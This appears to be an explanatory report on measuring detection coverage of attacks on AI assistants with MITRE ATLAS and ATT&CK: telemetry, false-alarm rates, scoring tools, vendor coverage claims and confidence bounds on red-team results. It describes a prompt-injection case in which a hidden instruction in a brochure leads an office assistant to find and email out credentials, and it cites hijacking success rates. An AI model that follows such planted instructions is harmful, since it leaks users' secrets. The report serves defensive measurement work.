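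Expel's *Mapping AI detections to MITRE ATLAS* (Crone, 2026) calls administrative records the control plane and content records the content plane. The control plane covers logins, changes to settings, and which tools an assistant can use. The content plane covers the text of prompts and the use of tools. Crone says most products that collect telemetry from AI platforms cover only the control plane.

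The administrative log of the brochure attack would show an employee logging in and using an assistant with permission to search files and send messages, which is ordinary activity. Content records add more detail, but each also has innocent explanations.

| Record | During the attack | Harmless activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Document text | Contains an instruction to an AI assistant | A training handout quotes a prompt injection |
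| Search terms | Include "password" | An employee has forgotten the guest Wi-Fi password |
| Outgoing message | Goes to an unfamiliar address | An employee writes to a new supplier |

Looking at the records together helps. In Crone's example, which is very close to the brochure case, an assistant reads a PDF containing a hidden instruction to search for credentials. The detection looks for instruction-like text that the user never typed, followed by a tool call unrelated to the user's request.

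Even this combination can be innocent. Suppose an employee uploads a supplier's set-up guide and tells the assistant to follow it. One step is to send the supplier the login to a shared account, so the assistant finds the login and emails it. The company may dislike this, but nobody attacked it. The document, the search and the message could all match those of an attack. Only the employee's request distinguishes the two cases, and OpenTelemetry doesn't record it by default.

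### The least telemetry that can tell them apart

Conventional security has the same difficulty with attackers who use a computer's normal administrative tools. Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call a technique ambiguous when its observable traces aren't enough to determine intent. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025) explained in the first phase of this research that defenders may not be able to tell some procedures from harmless activity until after a forensic investigation.

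The goal of the 2026 phase is to find the smallest set of records that is enough to distinguish attacks from normal use. Cunningham and Feffer require each log source to provide the observations needed to tell malicious from harmless activity, and to be detailed, prompt and reliable enough to be worth collecting.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Minimum Telemetry Requirements* turns this into six steps. The team describes malicious and harmless uses of a technique, studies how people carry it out, and identifies the patterns that separate the two. It then finds which logs contain those patterns, removes logs that add little, and tests the remaining logs by imitating the attack.

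The method is for ATT&CK techniques, but the company could apply it to the office assistant. The set-up guide shows that the company needs the employee's request. It also needs the search terms, the message's recipient and a conversation identifier that links them. The brochure's text would help an investigator find the cause, but the company might be able to detect the theft without it. The team can test this in the replay by removing the document text from the records and checking whether the rule still catches the thefts and ignores the set-up guide.

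When several logs could serve the same purpose, the Center scores them on the amount of detail, noise, delay, difficulty of evasion, range of procedures visible, and help in judging intent. Companies can add cost as a criterion. The scores help with comparison, but adding them up can hide a serious flaw. A log that arrives days late but is otherwise excellent could score 23 and rank above one that scores 20 and arrives within a minute. A company that needs to cancel a stolen credential quickly should set a maximum delay before comparing totals.

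Cunningham and Feffer say the project's participants tested and validated the scoring. They also used an AI model to extend the scores to more groups of techniques. Cunningham and Feffer give no figures for how many false alarms the chosen logs prevented, and they ask defenders to report how the method works for them.

### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even a rule that seldom makes mistakes can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose employees hold 100,000 conversations with the assistant over ten days, and ten of them contain an attack. The company is considering two rules:

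- The broad rule raises an alert whenever the assistant searches for credentials. It catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations.
- The narrow rule also requires that the employee didn't ask for the search and that a message then goes to an outside address. It catches 60% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless conversations.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
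| Attacks caught, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms, from 99,990 harmless conversations | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 38% |
| Time to review alerts, at 10 minutes each | 168 hours | Under 3 hours |

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of conversations that contain an attack. For the broad rule, d is 0.9, f is 0.01 and b is 0.0001.

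The broad rule catches nine attacks instead of six, but more than 99% of its alerts would be false, and two analysts would have to spend all their working time on them. The analysts would probably start closing alerts quickly, as those in the replay did, and miss some of the nine attacks. A red team that tested only attacks would not see this problem and would prefer the broad rule. For half of its alerts to be real, the broad rule could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

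The base rate in this example is a guess, and companies seldom know how often people attack them. If attacks were ten times rarer, fewer than 0.1% of the broad rule's alerts would be real attacks.

Red-team findings record attacks, so testers can't use them to measure a rule's false-alarm rate. Testers can add harmless conversations, but they need a great many. If a rule raises no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations, its true rate could still be as high as the broad rule's 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. It is more practical to run the rule on real traffic for several weeks without sending its alerts to analysts, then review what it flagged.

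### Scoring data, visibility and detection separately

DeTT&CT, a free tool that Marcus Bakker and a colleague developed at the Dutch bank Rabobank, helps a security team record which of these problems it has. Bakker explains in *DeTT&CT* that the team scores the quality of its data sources, its visibility of each ATT&CK technique, and its ability to detect that technique. The team can then compare the scores with the techniques from a red-team exercise.

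Mitropoulos explains that the data quality score covers five things: whether the logs include all relevant devices, contain the necessary fields, arrive on time, use consistent names, and go back far enough. Visibility is scored from 0 to 4. A company with 2,000 computers that receives records from only 50 should get a low score. One that can see programs start but not the instructions they received might still get a 3, although that is much like logging an assistant's tool calls without their arguments. Detection is scored from −1, for no detection, to 5. A 3 means that a rule catches known patterns but probably misses disguised or unusual ones. In Mitropoulos's experience, most organisations score around 3 even for the techniques they cover best.

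DeTT&CT uses ATT&CK, but the company could apply the same scales to the office assistant's ATLAS techniques by hand. The scores below are invented.

| Technique | Data | Visibility (0 to 4) | Detection (−1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | No document text | 0 | −1 |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | Search terms recorded, but one office missing | 2 | 1 |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Email system records every outgoing message | 3 | −1 |

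A chart of detections alone would show the same gap for the injection and the exfiltration. The company can start on the exfiltration immediately by writing a rule for records it already has, but it has to decide whether to keep the text of documents before it can start on the injection.

Teams can also mistake visibility for detection. When Mitropoulos demonstrated the tool, adding records of programs starting highlighted dozens more techniques on the chart, although nobody had written a new detection rule. The colours showed where detection might be possible. Bakker warns that even this overview is rough, partly because ATT&CK's lists of relevant data sources can be incomplete, so people still need to score visibility themselves. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) similarly distinguishes how much of a technique's behaviour defenders can see from how good their signals are.

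### Expel's map of its own detections

Expel's August 2026 account shows how a working security operations team labels detections with ATLAS. Crone gives two rules. Each detection gets one primary technique, and the label describes the observed behaviour rather than the intent an analyst suspects.

The first rule keeps one detection from filling several cells of a chart. The second suits ambiguous activity such as the assistant's file search. The rules are harder to apply to an attack with several steps. In Crone's PDF example, Expel uses two labels in sequence, prompt injection and tool misuse, though Crone presents this as mapping one detection. A company that copies this approach should decide whether the second label counts towards coverage.

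Crone also argues that labels help with the last link, recognition, because an analyst who has never seen an alert before can look up its ATLAS technique, read about related ones and know what to search for within about a minute. That seems plausible, but Crone gives no measurements of analysts working with and without the labels.

Expel claims to cover 13 of the 16 ATLAS tactics. It leaves out Reconnaissance, Resource Development and AI Attack Staging because attackers do this work on their own systems, before they reach the customer. Nobody at the office assistant's company, for example, could have watched the attacker write the brochure. It makes sense to label these tactics as unobservable and give the reason, because marking them as ordinary gaps would suggest that another rule or product could fill them.

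Still, Crone goes too far in saying that no security operations team could detect them from a customer's environment. An attacker might study a company by questioning its public chatbot, or test an attack on that chatbot before using it for real, and both would leave records. So it is better to judge whether defenders can observe each technique, or even each procedure, than to rule out a whole tactic.

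The platform also affects what defenders can observe. MITRE's October 2026 release of ATT&CK adjusted its phone detection strategies to account for the limits on what Android and iOS let defenders see. When a company uses a hosted AI system, some records may exist only at the supplier. The company could get them by changing its contract or buying a different service, so the missing records belong on its list of gaps.

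Counting tactics can also overstate coverage, because a single detection can be enough to claim a tactic, however many techniques it contains. In principle, Expel could reach its figure with 13 detections, each for a different technique. Those would cover 81% of the tactics but only 13% of the 101 techniques in the May 2026 version of ATLAS. Expel may well have many more detections, but Crone doesn't give the number for each tactic, their false-alarm rates or the results of any replayed attacks. Customers can see the labels in Expel's software, so they could count the detections under each tactic and ask Expel to join a replay of their own red-team findings.

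## How is a coverage percentage calculated, and how much does the formula matter?

A coverage percentage is the share of a list of attack techniques that count as covered. It depends on which techniques are on the list and what "covered" means, so a company could report 90%, 70%, 40% or 33% with the same defences and test results. Expel's 13 of 16 tactics reflects one set of these decisions.

### Four ways to count

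Suppose the office assistant's company chooses a list of 20 techniques. Eight don't apply, some because they use images and the assistant reads only text. The red team has time to test 10 of the other 12, and makes 20 attempts at each. The table gives invented results.

| Technique | Attempts stopped | Attempts that raised an alert | Stopped, alerted or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
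| B | 19 | 4 | 20 |
| C | 12 | 17 | 19 |
| D | 3 | 19 | 19 |
| E | 11 | 9 | 16 |
| F | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| G | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| H | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company could calculate coverage in four ways:

- Named control: the company has a control or detection rule intended for the technique. It has one for 14 of the 20, so coverage is 70%.
- At least once: the defences stopped or detected at least one attempt. They did so for every tested technique except J, so coverage is 90%.
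- Threshold: the defences stopped or detected a stated share of attempts. If that share is 95%, or 19 of 20 attempts, techniques A to D pass. Coverage is 40% of the techniques tested and 33% of the 12 that apply.
- Weighted mean: the company averages the shares, giving more weight to techniques it considers more important. With equal weights, coverage is 60%, because the defences stopped or detected 120 of the 200 attempts.

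Counting named controls takes the least work because it requires no testing. For example, MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the detection rules for each ATT&CK technique in four rule collections. The counts don't show whether the rules catch attacks. Cisco's *MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Map* similarly warns that a Cisco product's ability to see a technique doesn't guarantee detection or protection every time an attacker uses it.

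"At least once" is the easiest of the tested measures to pass. Technique I counts as covered even though 19 of 20 attempts succeeded unnoticed. More testing can also raise the figure while the defences stay the same. A defence that stops 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of stopping at least one of 20, and a 99% chance of stopping at least one of 100. NetSPI, which sells attack simulations, objects to a related practice in conventional security, where vendors claim to cover a whole technique after detecting a single procedure.

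The red team could use the same rule to claim success. Controls stopped all 20 attempts only for technique A, so attackers got through at least once with nine of the ten techniques, which is also 90%. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attack tool, measures attackers' coverage this way, as the share of techniques with at least one successful injection. This share grows with the number of successes, so the study compares attack tools at equal sample sizes.

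A threshold is stricter, but it treats every technique below it the same, so technique E, at 80%, counts no more than technique J, at 0%. Lowering the threshold to 80% would raise coverage from 40% to 50% of the tested techniques.

### Separate figures for stopping and detecting

All the tested figures so far count stopping an attempt and raising an alert about it equally. Calculating coverage separately for each gives lower percentages.

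| Measure, for the ten tested techniques | Stopped | Alerted | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| 95% threshold | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| Mean with equal weights | 40% | 30% | 60% |

Technique D passes the combined threshold because of its alerts. Controls stopped only three attempts, so the attacker succeeded 17 times. If D is the theft of a credential, the company would have to cancel the credential quickly each time. Controls stopped every attempt at technique A, but nobody knew an attack was under way.

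### Choosing the weights

The formula for the weighted mean is:

coverage = Σ w(t)p(t) / Σ w(t)

Here p(t) is the share of attempts at technique t that the defences stopped or detected, and w(t) is the technique's importance. The weights can change the result greatly. If the company considers I and J the most harmful and gives each a weight of 5 and every other technique a weight of 1, coverage falls from 60% to 34%. If it gives A and B the weights of 5 instead, perhaps because attackers use them most, coverage rises to 78%.

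Weighting by harm makes sense because successful attacks can have very different consequences. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the center's tests of an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude. Five malicious tasks succeeded 57% of the time on average. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to steal and delete a user's largest files and then demand a ransom. An equally weighted average treats these two tasks as equally serious.

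*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) reports both how often simulated attacks led to unauthorised actions and how much harm they did on average. It scores unauthorised actions by severity, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data. One defence checked every tool call against what the user's task permitted. With this defence, even an attacker who fully controlled the model managed an unauthorised action in only 23% of episodes, and average harm was 0.69 out of 10 because only low-severity actions got through. But writing a file scores 3 whatever the file says, so a false safety report would score 3 even if someone relied on it.

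A company could instead weight techniques by how often attackers use them, but this is difficult even for conventional attacks. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* found that a third of ATT&CK techniques appeared in none of 22 public sources during the study period. Weighting by mentions would give these techniques zero weight, although Cyentia describes the omissions as blind spots in reporting. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has analysed more than a million security events to learn which techniques organisations realistically need to defend against. But those events come from detections, so a technique that nobody can detect would look rare and get a low weight.

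### Choosing the denominator

Some of the company's 14 named controls may be for techniques that don't apply to the assistant. Only eight techniques don't apply, so at least six of the 12 relevant ones must have a control, and all 12 might. With a coverage figure of 70%, the company could therefore have controls for anywhere from 50% to 100% of the relevant techniques.

A company can reasonably remove techniques that don't apply, but it should record why it removed each one. Otherwise, anyone could raise the percentage by dropping the techniques that are hardest to defend against. Open Security Architecture's *MITRE ATT&CK and SP 800-53* shows how much removing techniques can raise the percentage without any change in an organisation's defences. It lists 706 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques, of which 466, or 66%, have at least one control from NIST's catalogue in a published mapping.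 The mapping marks another 96 as having no applicable control, and removing those raises the figure to 76%. Also removing the remaining 144, which don't appear in the mapping, would raise it to 100%.

Untested techniques belong in the denominator if they apply. Four of the 12 applicable techniques passed the 95% threshold and two are untested, so coverage is between four and six of 12. The company can report this as 33% to 50%, with two techniques still to test.

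Even for a single technique, the coverage percentage depends on the denominator. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, proposes counting implementations, meaning ways of carrying out a technique that differ in how they interact with the system. If a technique has eight known implementations and the company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, or 25%. A red team that tried only those two could record 100% for the technique.

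The result can also depend on where the assistant runs. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a prompt injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. A company that uses the model in both settings needs separate results for each.

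### What ten failed attacks can show

A small test can make a defence look better than it is. If ten independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 26%. At that rate, ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so 26% is the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. For n attempts without a success, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

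According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents using Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were an independent random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%. That bound applies only to attacks like those tested, because nobody can sample attacks that haven't been invented yet.

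The office assistant's threshold has the same problem. A technique that passes with 19 of 20 attempts could have a true rate as low as 78%, and one that passes with all 20 could have a rate as low as 86%. The testers would need 59 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the defences stop or detect at least 95% of attempts. If the true rate for all ten techniques were 90%, each would have a 39% chance of passing a 20-attempt test. About four would pass by luck, giving the same 40% coverage as in the example.

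Running more attempts won't correct an automated judge's scoring errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems with the same true attack success rate, 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so on average it reports a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. A person should therefore check a sample of each system's results, including apparent successes and apparent failures.

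### When attackers can keep trying

Attackers can often try again, so a defence that stops 95% of attempts may still let one through. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. To keep that chance below 5%, the defence would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

A human approval step has the same weakness. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who missed 10% of harmful requests and never got tired. When this reviewer was the only defence against a compromised model that kept sending requests, severe actions happened in 93% of episodes. Automatically denying requests after a fixed number per episode limited the damage, so the office assistant's approval step would benefit from a similar cap.

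Attempts are often not independent. Attacks succeed easily with some prompts or targets and almost never with others, so repeated attacks succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for one and 15 attempts on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the reported results with those expected if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

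| Target | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |

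To estimate the share of prompts that will succeed at least once in K attempts each, the analyst should calculate 1 − (1 − p)^K separately for each prompt, where p is its success rate, and then average the results. Suppose half of a red team's prompts succeed 10% of the time and the other half never succeed. After 50 attempts at each prompt, about 50% of the prompts would have succeeded at least once. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 5% would instead give 92%.

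*The Great Pretender* (2026) also gives each prompt its own success rate and contrasts two ways of combining attempts. One counts a prompt as successful if any attempt works, which describes an attacker who needs to succeed only once. The other counts it only if every attempt works, which describes how reliable the attack is. Over five attempts, a prompt that works half the time scores 97% by the first rule and 3% by the second.

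Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts by learning from their failures. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a competition in which teams that eventually succeeded needed an average of 89 submissions to get past a text classifier, 159 for a detector called TaskTracker and 506 for a language model acting as a judge. For the classifier, the standard deviation was 426, almost five times the average. The two would be about equal if every submission had the same chance of success, so some teams were probably much more skilled than others, or some tasks much harder. The number of attempts is still useful because one defence can take far more effort to beat than another, even if both eventually fail.

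Comparisons need the same number of attempts on each side. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts per request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older method had one attempt per request. With 392 independent attempts, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The office assistant's March and September tests could show a similar false difference if the red team tried each brochure once in March and 50 times in September.

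### Attacks with several steps

Suppose the company has no defence against the injection or the file search in the brochure attack, but a control on outgoing messages stops the credential from leaving in 95% of attacks. Only one of the three techniques passes the threshold, so technique coverage is 33%, even though nearly all the attacks fail. One reliable detection can also be enough to stop an attack if its alert arrives in time for someone to act.

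High technique coverage can also hide an undefended path. If a company covers 18 of 20 techniques, its coverage is 90%, but an attacker who needs only the other two can complete an attack without being stopped or noticed.

An analyst can multiply each detection's chance of missing an attack to get the chance that they all miss it, but only if the misses are independent. Three detections that each catch 90% of attacks would then together miss 0.1%. If all three miss the same attacks because one office's server sends no records, they would miss 10%, or 100 times as many.

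Running the whole attack and counting how often it succeeds is safer than multiplying success rates from separate tests of the three techniques, because conditions in those tests could differ from those in a complete attack. For the March test, multiplying the success rates of the three steps gives the correct overall rate, 45%, because each rate is based only on attempts that reached that step.

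An attack path can also include techniques from more than one list. Srivastava and colleagues recommend chaining ATLAS techniques, such as poisoning documents and misusing tools, with ATT&CK techniques, such as credential abuse. Separate percentages for ATLAS and ATT&CK would not show whether the company can catch an attack that uses both.

Averaging over attack paths can also be misleading. If a company detects 99% of attacks on two paths and 20% on a third, the average is 73%, but an attacker who uses the weak path has an 80% chance of going unnoticed. The company should report each important path separately and note whether the alert came before or after the damage.

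### What two companies counted

In February 2026, Gray Swan claimed to cover 13 of 14 ATLAS tactics directly, or 93%. The legend of its coverage map defines "direct" as "automated, production-ready", which doesn't measure the share of attacks the product stops, so the figure is closest to a count of named controls. The map dates its list of 14 tactics to October 2025, but Vectra AI counts 15 for that month, which would make the figure 13 of 15, or 87%.

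Gray Swan also claims direct coverage of 83% of "key techniques". The headline gives no count, and the percentage would be the same for 5 of 6 techniques or 55 of 66. For a company with an office assistant, a more relevant figure is Gray Swan's coverage of the 14 entries on AI agents that MITRE added in autumn 2025. It covers six of them, or 43%.

UltraViolet Cyber, a security services company, reports that one customer's coverage rose from 59 to 136 of 222 ATT&CK techniques, or from 26.6% to 61.3%. The denominator matches the full enterprise list in the April 2026 version of ATT&CK. The company's product, Equinox, also maps detections to ATLAS. The increase can be reported as 35 percentage points or as 130%, so it can sound moderate or dramatic.

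In its case study, UltraViolet Cyber calls the higher figure, 136, "potential coverage". Equinox identified detections that the customer could switch on or build, and each stayed in draft until staff approved it. Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* says the increase came "after implementation of the recommended detections". The case study supports the more cautious reading, that the customer could reach 136.

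The company tested the proposed rules on 30 days of past data and flagged any that would raise more than 30 alerts. This test helps estimate the analysts' workload but doesn't show how many attacks the rules would catch. UltraViolet also says about 39% of the techniques need additional log sources, which matches the 86 that would remain uncovered. To learn its actual coverage, the customer would need to count how many of the 77 added techniques have a rule running, then replay attacks and see which rules raise an alert.

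## What has conventional security learned about technique coverage as a measure?

Companies already use ATT&CK coverage to judge conventional security products. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to evaluate products they had deployed. To find out whether coverage suits that purpose, the researchers compared the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. These rules look for signs of attack in records from a company's computers. The researchers collected the rules in October 2022 and compared them with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK, ignoring sub-techniques because the vendors seldom used them as labels.

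### What the three products covered

A technique counted as covered if a product had at least one rule labelled with it. By that measure, coverage ranged from 48% to 55%.

| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | High-risk rules only | High-severity rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 (55%) | No risk score | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 (52%) | 25% | No severity score |
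| Elastic | 473 | 92 (48%) | 26% | 26% |

Severity is the damage an attack could do. Risk combines severity with confidence, the likelihood that an alert is a real attack. When Virkud and colleagues removed low- and medium-risk rules, coverage fell by about half for both Splunk and Elastic. Carbon Black has no risk score and lost much less coverage when they filtered its rules by severity. Each vendor assigns its own scores, so the table doesn't show that Carbon Black is the better product.

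Low-risk rules can still help an analyst reconstruct an attack that another rule has detected. But analysts with too many alerts will probably look at the low-risk ones last, so a technique covered only by low-risk rules could easily go unnoticed.

Counting tactics would have hidden the drop, because with only high-risk rules Splunk still covered 13 of 14 tactics and Elastic covered 12. Expel's figure of 13 of 16 ATLAS tactics could hide a similar difference.

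The vendors also had similar priorities. Ranking techniques by their share of each product's rules gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 between any two products, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique, running malicious code through trusted Windows programs. A company that bought all three products would have had rules for 138 techniques, or 72% of the list. Sigma, an open collection with hundreds of contributors, covered 79% by itself with 2,195 rules. Its quality checks may be less consistent, and excluding its less critical rules also lowered its coverage.

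Companies may detect much less than their products' rule sets suggest, because they have to switch the rules on and supply the right logs. Deepwatch's *Complete Detection Coverage*, a page from a security vendor, cites industry research on the monitoring systems that large companies run. These systems received an average of 259 types of log, which in theory was enough to detect more than 90% of ATT&CK techniques. On average, they had detections for only 21%. The 21% isn't directly comparable with the 48% to 55% for the three products, but the difference between 90% and 21% supports scoring visibility and detection separately, as DeTT&CT does.

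### Why 53 techniques had no rule

Fifty-three of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Three of the researchers read MITRE's description of each of the 53, including its advice on detection, and agreed on one or more likely reasons why the products had no rule for it.

| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known detection methods work poorly | 21 | Malware that runs only on its intended target |
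| The target isn't one of the monitored computers | 13 | Taking over cloud servers |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Stealing an application's access token |
| MITRE's advice is too vague to turn into a rule | 9 | Taking data from a configuration repository |
| The activity happens on someone else's platform | 8 | Researching a company on social media |
| Detection requires tracing a chain of events | 4 | Changing a company's cloud set-up |
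| The activity involves hardware or firmware | 3 | Plugging in a malicious device |
| The activity involves removable media | 3 | Copying data from a USB drive |
| The activity depends on human behaviour | 1 | Phishing for information |
| Unknown | 2 | Reading a user's browser information |

MITRE warned that the suggested detections were ineffective for 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row. For example, malware that runs only on its intended target first checks which computer it is on. A rule could flag programs that gather this information, but many harmless programs gather it too. Adding the rule would increase a vendor's technique coverage but also give its customers false alarms, so coverage can rise while detection gets worse.

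The researchers inferred these reasons from MITRE's text, and the vendors may have had other reasons. MITRE has also changed that text since, replacing the detection advice on ATT&CK's technique pages with detection strategies and analytics in October 2025. Vendors may now find it easier to write rules for some techniques that had only vague advice in 2022.

### One command, two techniques

Virkud and colleagues also tested whether a technique label means the same thing in different products. They looked for rules whose descriptions named the same threat, such as a piece of malware, a software vulnerability or a hacking group, and found 37 threats that at least two products named. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Overall, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

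That figure probably overstates the disagreement. A hacking group does many things, so one vendor's rule may detect how the group breaks in while another's detects how it steals data, and those rules should have different labels. Stronger evidence of disagreement comes from rules that detect the same action.

One such pair, from Elastic and Splunk, detects suspicious uses of nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses. Both rules raise an alert when someone runs the tool with certain options, and they differ in only one option, so many of the same commands would trigger both. Elastic labels its rule Application Layer Protocol (T1071), under the command and control tactic, in which an attacker sends instructions to a computer. Splunk labels its rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), under the tactic of taking data out. Both labels are reasonable because attackers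 can use address lookups for either purpose.

An analyst using Elastic might conclude that an attacker was trying to control the computer, while one using Splunk might look for stolen data. The labels also affect coverage. A company that used Elastic and had no other rules for the two techniques would have a gap at T1048. If it bought Splunk to fill the gap, its chart would show two covered techniques instead of one, but it would have gained little more than a near-copy of a rule it already had.

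Labels can differ even within one product. Carbon Black had two rules for the NotPetya malware, and every event that triggered the first would also trigger the second, but only the second had the label for credential dumping.

MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be a good thing. That makes sense if an analyst uses the label to start an investigation, since another product's label may suggest another explanation. But when someone counts labels to compare products, the totals depend on which reasonable label each vendor chose.

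### What MITRE proposes to measure

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has developed measures of the coverage that a coloured cell in a technique matrix represents. One is implementation coverage, which Feffer proposes. An implementation is more specific than a technique but leaves out details such as which group used it or what the group named its files.

Her example is an attacker who creates a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a chosen time. The attacker can do this with PowerShell, with the Windows program schtasks.exe, by changing the Registry (the Windows settings database), or with a task definition file. If a company's only rule looks for schtasks.exe, its implementation coverage is 25%, counting just these four methods, and an attacker who edits the Registry directly will not trigger the rule.

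*Part 13* (2024), by the security company SpecterOps, similarly argues against judging coverage from one test, because different tools can produce the same behaviour in different ways. SpecterOps had examined five tools that find out who is logged in to other computers.

The Center listed the implementations by combining ATT&CK's examples with Atomic Red Team, a library of small attack tests, and using a language model to break the material into steps. Coverage is better measured against this list than against the technique label, but the list still contains only known methods. Virkud and colleagues had warned that ATT&CK's examples are too few for this purpose because MITRE includes only those it can verify.

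The Center also scores the quality of a detection in two ways. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the signal that a rule reads. Precision is how well that signal separates attacks from harmless activity. Version 2.0.0 of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid* grades robustness on five levels, according to what the signal depends on:

1. A value that changes easily, such as a file name.
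2. A tool that the attacker brings.
3. A tool that is already on the computer.
4. Something that some implementations of the technique require.
5. Something that the technique always requires.

The model also has a second dimension for the source of the data, such as an application or the core of the operating system.

A detection rule can raise few false alarms and still be easy to evade, or the reverse. If a company looks for a scheduled task name that only one piece of malware uses, an alert is almost certainly real, but the attacker can avoid it by choosing another name. A rule that flags any new scheduled task is much harder to avoid, but ordinary software creates tasks too. The company might combine a broad signal with a more specific one by flagging any new task that runs a program from an unusual folder.

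The 2026 phase of the project automates the scoring. Feffer describes a calculator that reads Sigma rules, finds the data fields they use, and looks up those fields' standard robustness and precision scores. It also works out which implementations the rules can observe. Because it analyses the rules without running attacks, a company still has to check that the necessary logs arrive and that an alert appears.

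The Center for Threat-Informed Defense followed this with two case studies of Windows detections. The first examined 144 Sigma rules that read Windows Security logs and concluded that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or good the coverage is. The second examined coverage of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies have linked to the Chinese state, and found that high technique coverage can hide missing implementations and weaknesses in robustness and precision. Volt Typhoon is a demanding test because it relies heavily on tools built into Windows that administrators also use.

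Precision scores are general, but false alarms depend on what a company's staff and software normally do. Virkud and colleagues recommend that organisations share which rules cause false alarms, since many of the causes will be the same elsewhere. They knew of no product that collected this feedback systematically.

### ATT&CK Evaluations have no winners

MITRE also tests products directly through ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018. It imitates a known group's attack against products whose vendors have signed up, and publishes what each product detected at each step. From 2020 to 2023, the grades showed whether a product only recorded the activity, raised a general alert, or identified the attacker's tactic or technique.

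In the first evaluation, the testers turned off all features that block attacks to measure detection separately, according to Microsoft (2018), one of the first vendors to take part. This let them test detection of later steps that an early block could have prevented, but the results don't show how many attacks a product would have stopped in normal use.

MITRE names no winners and describes the results as a starting point for buyers. It also says that some techniques matter more than others. Ranking the products would require a single score, and the right one depends on the buyer. A company with many experienced analysts might prefer a product that records every step in detail, while one with a small team might prefer fewer, clearer alerts.

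Vendors still advertise figures of their own. Virkud and colleagues found at least 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, 12 of which promoted their results in the Evaluations. In 2022, for example, CrowdStrike advertised 99% detection coverage in an evaluation of security service providers.

Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that their customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure. As the researchers define it, 90% coverage means only that a product has at least one rule for 90% of the techniques.

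Virkud and colleagues also cite an independent test, published in 2021, of eleven products against four attack scenarios. Every product missed at least one attack. The test was small and used older products, but it measured whether they detected complete attacks, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know.

### What coverage charts are good for

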